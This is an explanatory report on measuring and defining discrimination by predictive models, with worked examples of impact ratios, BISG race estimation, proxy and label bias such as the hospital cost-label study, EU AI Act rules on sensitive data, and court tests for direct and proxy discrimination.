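Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were correct. A lender could approve its best male applicants and an equal share of women chosen at random, and the impact ratio would be 1. Analysts therefore also check calibration and compare error rates, the two standards that COMPAS could not satisfy together. These standards conflict when groups have different base rates, which in lending are the shares of applicants who would repay. Suppose 68 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay, and the lender wants 80% of approved applicants in each group to repay and 90% of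 those who would repay in each group to get a loan. To meet both targets, it must approve about 61 men who would repay and about 15 who would default, or 48% of all the men who would default. For women, it must approve 45 who would repay and about 11 who would default, or 22.5% of all the women who would default. The lender can equalise any two of these three rates across the groups, but it cannot equalise all three unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. If its predictions were perfect and it approved everyone who would repay and no one else, the selection rates would still be 68% and 50%. To equalise them, it would have to refuse some applicants who would repay or approve some who would default.

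### Choosing the pool and the threshold

The impact ratio depends on who counts as an applicant. The Leadership Conference explains that courts generally compare the people selected with those who were qualified and available for the job, rather than with the whole population. Suppose that 100 of the large employer's male applicants and 150 of its female applicants lacked a licence that the job advertisement required, and that the employer selected none of them. Among licensed applicants, it selected 200 of 300 men (67%) and 105 of 150 women (70%), so the disparity against women disappears.

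But this comparison leaves out the effect of the licence requirement itself. Only 50% of the women had a licence, against 75% of the men, so the requirement has an impact ratio of 0.67. If the job doesn't need the licence, excluding unlicensed applicants from the pool hides the disparity that the requirement caused. An analyst should restrict the pool to people the model scored when assessing the model, but should also include the people whom earlier requirements removed when assessing the whole hiring process.

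In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court considered minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards in Alabama. It accepted national figures showing that these requirements would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. Figures for actual applicants might have been misleading, because women who knew they did not meet the requirements had little reason to apply.

The pool also varies between places. The Stanford AI Lab points out that the same policy may have a large disparate impact in one location and none in another. A vendor that tests a hiring model on its own historical data cannot be sure that a customer with different applicants will get the same ratio.

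The threshold matters too, as the lender's move from 0.50 to 0.80 showed. Suppose men's scores average 60, women's average 55, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Score needed | Men selected | Women selected | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 69% | 15 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 50% | 31% | 19 | 0.62 |
| 70 | 16% | 7% | 9 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.27 |

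The model satisfies the four-fifths rule at a threshold of 50 and fails it at every higher threshold shown. An employer that raised the threshold from 60 to 80 could say it had reduced the gap from 19 points to less than 2, but women's chances relative to men's would have fallen by more than half. A vendor therefore cannot give a single impact ratio for a model without knowing how selective its customers will be. If an employer fills its vacancies from the top of a ranking, the threshold changes with the number of vacancies.

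### Estimating race when nobody recorded it

All of these calculations require the analyst to know which group each applicant belongs to. Employers often record sex and race, but US credit rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages. Regulators and lenders have estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address. The CFPB, for example, has used BISG to look for disparities in car loans.

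The method starts with census figures on the racial composition of people with each surname. It then uses the person's neighbourhood to update these probabilities:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σₖ [ P(k | s) × P(g | k) ]

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the neighbourhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's members who live in the neighbourhood. The denominator adds up the same product for every group k, so the probabilities sum to 1.

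For example, suppose a country has only Black and white residents. Of the people with a certain surname, 40% are Black and 60% are white. One neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, leaving out the common factor of 1/10,000. The probability that a person with this surname and address is Black is therefore 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. If the person lived in a neighbourhood that was home to 1 in every 10,000 Black residents and 4 in every 10,000 white residents, the probability would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 2.4), or 14%.

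The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. Someone with a Vietnamese surname is more likely than other Asian Americans to live near Vietnamese families. The surname data also leave out rare names, and people may change their surname when they marry. Many surnames are common among both Black and white Americans, so the estimate often depends mainly on the address. It tends to be wrong for Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods and for white people in mostly Black ones.

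These mistakes can distort the impact ratio in either direction. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans in the north of a city and 1,000 in the south. BISG gives everyone in the north an 80% probability of being Black and everyone in the south a 20% probability, and these figures are correct on average. An analyst could assign each person to the more likely race, so everyone in the north counts as Black. Alternatively, the analyst could count each northern applicant as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The table shows the impact ratio for Black applicants at two lenders.

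| | True ratio | Assigning the likelier race | Weighting by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 40% of applicants in the north and 60% in the south, whatever their race | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Approves 30% of Black and 50% of white applicants in both areas | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The first lender's decisions depend only on the area. Weighting measures the disparity correctly, while assigning each applicant the likelier race exaggerates it. The second lender treats Black and white neighbours differently, and both methods understate the disparity. With weighting, the lender appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule, because it approves 34% of applicants in the north and 46% in the south, and the analyst cannot see the race of those approved within each area. In real data surnames also vary, which helps to separate neighbours, but the same problem arises whenever a lender treats people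 of different races with similar BISG probabilities differently.

An analyst who then calculates z as if race were known will also overstate the precision of the result. A better check is to test BISG on mortgage applicants, many of whom have reported their race, although they may differ from applicants for other loans.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

EU data protection law makes disparate impact harder to measure because it restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An EU employer can therefore usually compare its selection rates for men and women more easily than those for different ethnic groups. Estimating ethnicity from names may not avoid the restrictions, because the Court of Justice has held that data from which someone can infer a sensitive trait may also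 count as sensitive.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally contained a limited exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them or put them on the market) use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and to assess people's creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader exception, *Article 4a*. The change entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

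Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The European Union explained that bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate, such as tools that score applications for public permits.

An organisation that relies on the exception must show that using the sensitive data is strictly necessary. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate. The organisation must limit re-use of the sensitive data, protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation, control access to it and record why it was needed. It may not pass the data to other parties, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

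In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies urged legislators to keep the strict necessity requirement, according to the National Law Review. The negotiated text restored that standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

These conditions could make repeated audits difficult. An employer that corrects its model and deletes the ethnicity data may need to collect it again to check whether the disparity has returned. The ban on access by other parties may also make it harder to use outside auditors.

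Article 4a permits use of the data but expressly does not require organisations other than providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but the EU has postponed it from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until then, they may use sensitive data to prepare. The ban on indirect discrimination already applies, so an employer that decides not to measure its model's results can still be liable for them.

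## How protected traits reach a model that is not given them

An employer that wants to avoid discrimination may begin by deleting race and sex from the data it uses to build a model. Computer scientists call this omission of protected attributes "fairness through unawareness". The model will pass every flip test, since it has no race or sex input to flip, but its results may hardly change. Past labels may be lower for one group because of earlier disadvantage, and the remaining inputs usually differ between groups too. The training procedure keeps any input that helps to predict the label, even if it helps only because it is correlated with race or sex.

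### A penalty for a postcode

Suppose an employer trains a model to predict the ratings that managers gave to past employees. The employees all did equally good work and deserved 70 points, but the managers gave members of group A only 60. Half of the employees lived in the North postcode and half in the South. Group A made up 80% of the employees in North and 20% of those in South. The postcode itself had no effect on ratings, so members of group A got 60 points in either place.

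The employer deletes the column for group membership and gives the model only the postcode. The best prediction for each postcode is then the average rating of the people who live there. That is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62 in North and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 70 = 68 in South, so the model learns a 6-point penalty for living in North.

Because 80% of group A live in North, the model's average prediction for group A is 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 68 = 63.2. For everyone else it is 66.8. The model never received group membership, but it reproduces 3.6 points of the 10-point gap. The table shows the results for more and less segregation.

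| Group A's share of North and South | Penalty for living in North | Gap between the groups' average predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 6 | 3.6 |
| 95% and 5% | 9 | 8.1 |
| 100% and 0% | 10 | 10 |

If d is the difference between group A's shares of the two postcodes, the penalty is 10 × d and the gap is 10 × d². The gap contains d squared because segregation determines both how large the penalty for North is and how much more often members of group A receive it.

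The penalty also affects people outside group A. Someone in North who is not in the group gets a prediction of 62, although managers would have given them 70. A member of group A in South gets 68 and avoids most of the effect of the managers' prejudice.

### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians know this effect as omitted-variable bias. It arises when a model leaves out something that affects the outcome and is correlated with an input the model does use. The input's weight then absorbs part of the missing effect. With a single input, as in this example,

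learned weight = input's own effect + (effect of the omitted trait × d)

For the postcode, this gives 0 + (−10 × 0.6) = −6. Xiang's *Algorithmic Bias* (2021), a law review article, attributes the outsized influence of proxies on decisions to omitted-variable bias.

If the employer had kept the column for group membership, training would have given it a weight of −10 and the postcode a weight of 0. Deleting the column moved part of the penalty to the postcode. But keeping it would not have made the model fair. Neither version corrects the faulty ratings, and the model with the column would have deducted the full 10 points from every member of group A.

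Researchers usually worry about omitted-variable bias because it leads to wrong conclusions about causes. Someone who saw the weight of −6 might think living in North makes people worse at their jobs. An employer that only wants to predict ratings has less reason to notice a problem, because −6 is the best possible weight when postcode is the only input.

The example combines a prejudiced label with a revealing input, but data can disadvantage a group in other ways. In July 2015, Barocas and Selbst warned the EEOC about poorly chosen labels, patchy records and coarse inputs as well (*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, 2015). Their article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) became a standard reference. Barocas and Selbst were less worried about masking. They argued that intentional discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from an expensive search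 for obscure proxies.

### One revealing input

A single input can reveal a protected trait. Amazon built a model to filter job applications and trained it on past résumés, labelled by whether the company had hired the applicant. It had hired women less often. According to Xiang, the model learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges, and it treated "chess club" as a good sign but "women's chess club" as a bad one. Amazon revealed in 2018 that it had abandoned the project.

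If a developer deletes the names of women's colleges, the training procedure will search for the next best substitute. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that denying a model the most intuitive proxies makes it use less intuitive ones. If the employer in the example deleted the postcode but kept the name of each person's secondary school, much of the penalty would probably move to schools in North.

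It is also hard to guess which inputs reveal the most about a protected trait. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which the usual inputs for pricing a loan predicted race better than ZIP codes did. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, says that online purchases and location data may also track race more closely than a ZIP code does.

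### Many weak inputs

Many inputs that are each weakly correlated with a protected trait can together predict it accurately. Suppose an employer records yes-or-no facts that are each true of 60% of group A and 40% of everyone else. If the groups are equally large, someone who guesses a person's group from one fact will be right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of five facts raises this to 68%, 25 facts to 85%, and 101 facts to 98%.

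Researchers call this redundant encoding, because the other inputs already contain the information in the deleted column. This report uses the term proxy capacity for how well someone can recover a protected attribute from a set of inputs. An analyst can measure it by training a second model to predict the attribute from those inputs and calculating its AUC. High proxy capacity does not prove that the original model relies on the information. If group membership did not help to predict the label, reconstructing it would not reduce the model's training error.

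The calculation above assumes that the facts are unrelated among members of the same group, but real inputs often overlap. If all 101 facts recorded the same thing in different ways, they would reveal no more than one. Cheng and colleagues tested how much this matters using the medical records of about 5.2 million US patients. They first predicted patients' race from names and addresses, then added more than 1,000 other inputs, including insurance plans, allergies, vital signs and diagnoses. The added inputs improved the predictions very little, and many errors remained.

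This is good evidence that not every large dataset reveals race almost perfectly, but it concerns what medical records add to names and addresses, and many models receive neither. Other kinds of data can be far more revealing. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which models identified patients' race from X-ray images with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. In another study, models distinguished Black from white patients using clinical notes, with an AUC of up to 0.83, although more than 40 physicians could not do so from the same notes. Applicants' own writing may also reveal their background, for instance through dialect.

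### Health costs as a label for health needs

Label bias is systematic error in the labels that disadvantages one group. The managers' prejudiced ratings are one example, but a label can also accurately record something other than what the model is meant to predict.

US hospitals use commercial models to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex needs help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

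The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. Although the model did not use race, Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

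The disparity arose because the model was meant to find patients with great health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict their medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own behaviour.

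To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, the share was 26.7%. The chronic-condition model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

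A separate simulation in the same study produced a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile of the original model's scores. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The result measures the size of the problem, but a hospital could not expect the same increase just from retraining its model, because the simulation used patients' race and actual health.

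Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random among those with similar scores.

Deleting inputs that reveal race would probably not have solved this problem. The model's inputs included past spending, which helps predict future spending. A patient who had trouble getting care last year has lower past costs, even if nothing else in the record indicates their race.

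After the study appeared, New York's insurance regulators began investigating the model, which Xiang identifies as a product of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services extended its anti-discrimination rules to tools that support decisions about patient care. *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (Swisher, 2026) notes that the rule does not explicitly address proxy discrimination. Researchers have also looked for ways to detect a bad label before anyone uses the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that could identify the least biased of three labels, including total costs and chronic conditions, from only 1,024 patients' records.

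A better label is not always available. As *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* explains, even a recorded diagnosis can depend on the clinician's judgement and the clinic's resources. A model's inputs can also be inaccurate. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups than others.

### Too few cases from a group

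A model may also work poorly for a group because its training data contain few members of that group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* gives the example of the Framingham heart-risk score, which worked well for white people of European descent but overestimated risk in a population that its data did not represent.

Under-representation does the most harm when different inputs predict success in different groups. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer whose few excellent older workers have different credentials from its many excellent younger ones. A model trained on these workers will learn to give more weight to the younger workers' credentials.

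Suppose younger workers with a certificate perform 10 points better than those without it, but older workers perform equally well either way because they learned the job before the certificate existed. Half of each group hold it. If 90% of the training data come from younger workers, a model with only this input will give the certificate a weight of 9 points. It will therefore score older workers without the certificate 9 points below those with it, even though both perform equally well.

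Collecting more data on older workers will help only partly. If the two groups were equally large, the weight would be 5, which is too high for older workers and too low for younger ones. To predict well for both, the model needs a worker's age, or something that reveals it, as an input.

### Comparing the causes

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared these problems by introducing them into seven public datasets. None of the models received the protected attribute as an input. The researchers simulated under-representation by removing some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and label bias by changing some or all of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They tested the models on unaltered data and repeated each experiment ten times.

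The table shows the gap in true positive rate, the share of people with a favourable label whom the model correctly identifies. A gap of 8 means the rate was 8 percentage points higher in the advantaged group.

| What the model predicts, and the attribute | Proxy capacity (AUC) | Gap with unaltered data | Gap with the group removed | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
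| Chest conditions, by sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Local violent crime, by race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

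Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data had little effect. The gap grew by a statistically significant amount in only two cases, chest conditions and income by sex. Label bias widened the gap much more, especially where the proxy capacity was above 0.9. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, the gap did not change significantly even when the researchers changed every favourable label in the disadvantaged group.

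A model with strong proxies can learn to lower its predictions mainly for the disadvantaged group, but one with weak proxies cannot distinguish the groups, so it lowers its predictions for everyone. In the employment data, changing the labels reduced the true positive rate of both groups. Similarly, in the postcode example, if group A made up half of each postcode, the employer's model would predict 65 for everyone. The gap would be zero, but all employees would get less than the 70 they deserve.

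Ceccon and colleagues also removed the inputs that revealed the most about protected traits, one at a time, and found that biased labels then produced smaller disparities. In the income data, removing only the input most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the disparities. The same step barely changed the results for employment, where the proxies were already weak.

One result gives limited evidence that a group can be better off if the training data leave it out. When the researchers changed 20% of the favourable labels, removing the disadvantaged group altogether gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight cases, but only one of these differences, for income by marital status, was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The researchers warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest that organisations with scarce, reliable data on a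 disadvantaged group use it to test models rather than to train them.

The experiments treat the original labels as correct. If those labels were already biased, as arrest records may be, the true gaps could be larger than the table shows. An organisation that tests its model on data with the same bias as its training data may miss the bias for the same reason.

A model trained on correct labels can still produce unequal results. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications from a richer and a poorer group. Even when the groups were the same size and the approvals had no deliberate bias, their model wrongly rejected qualified applicants from the poorer group more often.

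Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" with each dataset. It would report the difference in the groups' sizes, how much better a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in one group than in the other, and the proxy capacity. This could help developers decide whether to repair the labels or remove some inputs. The researchers have not set thresholds for how much bias is too much, and they acknowledge that the numbers may not distinguish biased data from real differences between groups.

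### When a proxy is also a good predictor

Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that built a tool to predict which employees would soon leave their jobs. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv knew that where people live could be highly correlated with race, so it stopped using distance as an input, though other companies kept it.

An input like this can both predict performance and act as a proxy for a protected trait. Suppose the long commute from North lowers performance by 2 points, in addition to the managers' prejudice against group A. The formula for omitted-variable bias then gives the postcode a weight of −2 + (−10 × 0.6) = −8. The employer can truthfully say that the postcode is relevant to the job, but three-quarters of the penalty comes from prejudice. Deleting the postcode removes the legitimate 2 points along with the 6 that come from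 prejudice.

Removing the postcode can make the model more or less accurate, depending on what the employer measures. In the original example, where the postcode has no effect of its own, a model without it would predict 65 for everyone. This predicts the managers' ratings less accurately than 62 and 68 do. But everyone's work is really worth 70, and the typical (root-mean-square) error against that figure falls from 5.8 points to 5. An employer that checked only the ratings would wrongly conclude that removing the postcode had made its model worse.

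If the label is sound and the groups differ, removing a proxy can harm the group the removal was meant to protect. Xiang considers a model that predicts patients' risk of death to help doctors choose between treatment and hospice care. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women with some illness die within six months, and the hospital refers patients to hospice care if their predicted risk is at least 50%. With equal numbers of men and women, a model with no information about sex will predict 50% for everyone, and the hospital will stop treating women whose real risk is 40%.

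Now suppose the model's inputs also include whether a patient takes a certain medicine. The medicine has no effect on survival, but 80% of the women and 20% of the men take it. The model will predict 44% for people who take the medicine and 56% for those who do not, and most women will then get treatment. If this input were removed because it is a proxy for sex, those women would go back to being sent to the hospice.

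Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly an input must correlate with a protected group to cause concern, or how relevant it must be to justify its use despite that correlation. They call models with this problem "too good" because the models accurately predict existing differences. They argue that disparate-impact law handles such cases poorly, since an employer can defend its model by showing that it accurately predicts a job-related trait. Swisher makes a similar point about ZIP codes, which an employer can defend as a measure of commuting time or the local labour market.

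## What makes the use of a proxy discrimination

A lender can defend almost any input by showing that it predicts repayment. If the input is also a proxy, the definition of proxy discrimination determines whether that defence should succeed. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have defined the term in incompatible ways, so a model can meet one definition and not another.

### One postcode, two explanations

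Suppose a lender predicts repayment from postcode alone. Half of its applicants live in North and half in South. Group A makes up 80% of applicants in North and 20% in South, and everyone else belongs to group B. In the lender's records, 74% of past borrowers in North and 86% in South repaid. The lender approves applicants with a predicted repayment probability of at least 0.80, so it refuses everyone in North. It approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.25.

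At least two explanations fit these records. The table shows the share of borrowers who repaid under each.

| | Group A, North | Group A, South | Group B, North | Group B, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-driven case | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Area-driven case | 74% | 86% | 74% | 86% |

In the group-driven case, members of group A repay less often wherever they live, perhaps because employers are quicker to dismiss them. In the area-driven case, people in North repay less often regardless of their group, perhaps because a large factory closed there. The model, its decisions and the impact ratio are the same in both cases.

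### Why the postcode predicts repayment

Prince and Schwarcz count only the group-driven case as proxy discrimination. They define it as a type of disparate impact in which a neutral practice is useful to the firm at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. The firm does not have to know this. In the area-driven case, the postcode would be just as useful if the two groups were spread evenly across the city, so the lender's rule has a disparate impact but is not proxy discrimination.

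Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic grounds, but probably not on grounds of race, even though most of the people who pay more may be Black.

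One test is to add the protected attribute to the model and see if the input still predicts the outcome. For example, a 12-point difference between two postcodes falls to zero once the model includes group membership if the group drives the difference, but stays at 12 if the area does. The Colorado Division of Insurance used the same idea in a 2023 draft regulation, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). The draft treated any input whose weight shifted between the models with and without the protected attribute as a possible contributor to unfair discrimination.

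Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that the result can depend on the training method. If two inputs predict an outcome equally well, a common method called ridge regression may divide the weight equally between them. Each input's weight then falls when the other is added, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

Federal Reserve economists used a similar definition to study credit scores. In *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) asked whether an input's predictive power came from "acting as a surrogate for group membership" rather than from predicting repayment within groups. They called this surrogate effect "disparate impact", although the legal term is much broader. Using credit records linked to demographic data, they found no evidence of the effect by race, ethnicity or gender. They found a limited effect by age,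 where credit-history inputs appeared to lower older people's scores and raise younger people's.

The two definitions may diverge when an input is predictive for both reasons. The employer's model in the previous section learned an 8-point penalty for living in North, of which 2 points reflected the commute and 6 reflected managers' prejudice. Prince and Schwarcz would count this as proxy discrimination, because the postcode's usefulness came partly from its link to group A. It is less clear how the Federal Reserve economists' definition applies, because its wording contrasts the two sources of predictive power.

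Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that the Federal Reserve's definition depends on what the model predicts. Under it, a postcode could be a surrogate for race when a lender predicts repayment, but not when an insurer predicts flood damage. Sharma proposes measuring how much an input reveals about group membership, whatever the task. Sharma works for the lending platform Upstart, which has applied for patents on the method. A measure that ignores the task is convenient for a company that wants to vet its inputs once. But it cannot distinguish a postcode that predicts an outcome because of residents' group membership from one that predicts it because of the area itself, since the postcode reveals the same amount about group membership in both cases.

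A more serious weakness is that both definitions rely on recorded outcomes. Suppose debt collectors give borrowers in North less time to pay because most borrowers there belong to group A. Recorded defaults will then be higher in North for both groups, and the postcode will pass the test even though prejudice produced the difference.

### What the model does with the postcode

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model instead. They search for a component, such as one step of a calculation, that is strongly associated with a protected attribute and also influences the output. They illustrate this with a bank that serves two mostly white and two mostly Black ZIP codes:

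- If the bank refuses both Black ZIP codes, it is using ZIP code as a proxy for race.
- If it refuses one white and one Black ZIP code, it is not, since the line it draws has nothing to do with race.
- If it approves applicants with a strong interest in a loan in the white ZIP codes, and those with little interest in the Black ones, it is again using a proxy.

In the last example, suppose half of the applicants of each race have a strong interest in a loan. The bank then approves half of each race, so its impact ratio is 1, but the Black applicants it approves are those least likely to take the loan. An analyst who compared only selection rates would miss this. Examining the model would reveal the step that separates Black from white ZIP codes.

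Datta and colleagues require the association to run both ways, so the component must predict the protected attribute and the attribute must predict the component. Given enough inputs, a computer can predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way test would find proxy use in most machine learning models. In the postcode example, the association is 0.16 on their scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that each can be predicted exactly from the other. The postcode is very influential, since replacing an applicant's postcode with that of a randomly chosen applicant changes the decision half the time. Whether this counts as using a proxy depends on the thresholds the analyst sets for association and influence. The answer is the same in the group-driven and area-driven cases, because the definition does not include repayment.

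A model can meet this definition without being objectionable. Tschantz imagines a gym that predicts which exit customers will use from the locker room they changed in. The locker room reveals a customer's sex almost perfectly and influences the prediction, but it would be odd to call this discrimination. Datta and colleagues therefore have a person judge whether each use of a proxy is acceptable. They note that US law does not treat hairstyles as proxies for race, even when the correlation is high.

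### Causal paths from trait to decision

Other researchers ask whether the protected attribute causes the decision through the proxy. In the postcode example, the path would be

group membership → postcode → decision

where each arrow means "affects". The first arrow might exist because landlords in South turn away members of group A.

Tschantz reports that Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as anything downstream of the protected attribute in such a diagram that the analyst chooses to label a proxy. Under their definition, proxy discrimination occurs if changing the proxy would change the decision. If landlords affect where group A lives, the lender's postcode rule meets this definition in both the group-driven and area-driven cases.

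The definition also includes effects that pass through other inputs. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives heavy weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's degree subject. If studying computer science leads people to gain more experience, changing an applicant's degree subject would also change their experience and therefore their score. The model could then discriminate through degree subject even though it barely uses that input.

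But the definition leaves out proxies that merely share a cause with the trait. Tschantz gives the example of an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so requires applicants to be willing to collect shopping carts. Good health makes people both cheaper to insure and more willing to do this work:

low healthcare costs ← good health → willingness to collect carts

Neither of the outer two causes the other, so willingness to collect carts is not a proxy under this definition. But the employer chose the requirement because it screens out people with health problems.

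Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is broader. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, allowing everything that group membership affects to change as well. In symbols,

P(Ŷ(z) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | X = x, Z = z)

for every possible decision y and every other group z′. Here Z is the person's actual group, X stands for their recorded inputs, and Ŷ(z′) is the decision they would have got as a member of z′. The right-hand side is still conditional on the person's real group and inputs, because these tell the analyst about background factors that would stay the same, such as family size.

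Of every 100 members of group A, 80 live in North. Suppose that if they had belonged to group B, 20 of those 80 would still live in North, and the other 60 would live in South and get a loan. A member of group A whom the lender refused would therefore have had a 75% chance of approval as a member of group B, so the decision is not counterfactually fair.

In the basic form of this standard, any causal path from the trait to the decision counts as discrimination, even one through income or past repayment. Later researchers developed versions that let the analyst declare some paths acceptable. All of these definitions require a causal diagram, and two analysts who disagree about one arrow can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The objections to counterfactuals that apply to the flip test also apply to these definitions.

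### Inseparable and merely correlated proxies

European courts have developed a narrower standard for direct discrimination, which Weerts and colleagues summarise as a two-part test. The input must have proxy capacity, which here means that it is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. There must also be proxy use, meaning that the input led the model to treat someone less favourably.

In the UK, judges look for an exact correspondence, in which everyone who loses out because of the criterion has the protected attribute. The leading case is *James v Eastleigh* (1990). A council let people swim for free once they reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men lost out, so the rule discriminated directly, even though it didn't affect men younger than 60 or older than 64.

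The EU's Court of Justice can be more flexible about how closely a proxy must match a protected characteristic. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require head coverings. The match is not exact, since such a ban might also affect someone who wears a large political badge.

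Weerts and colleagues argue that most of these cases fit a single test, which is whether the person would have met the criterion but for the protected attribute. Even a strong correlation between the criterion and the attribute is not enough for direct discrimination. In a country without same-sex marriage, a gay couple could say that they would be married but for their sexual orientation, so a credit model that favours married applicants there would discriminate directly against them.

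US census data illustrate the difference. Of 2,331 people recorded as wives, all but three were women, and a man in the same marriage would have been recorded as a husband. All 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but it makes little sense to say that they would have come from another country if their race had been different. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth is not enough to presume their ethnic origin.

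Several inputs can together form an inseparable proxy. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, its graduates above a certain age are all men. A model that combines school and age could therefore pick out a group made up only of men, although neither input does so alone. Courts have not yet decided how complicated a combination they will consider.

The second part of the test requires the proxy to have had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not be the main cause. In *B v A* (2007), a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended. She argued that she would not have lost her job but for being a woman. The tribunal rejected her claim because the reason for the dismissal was the breakdown of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background.

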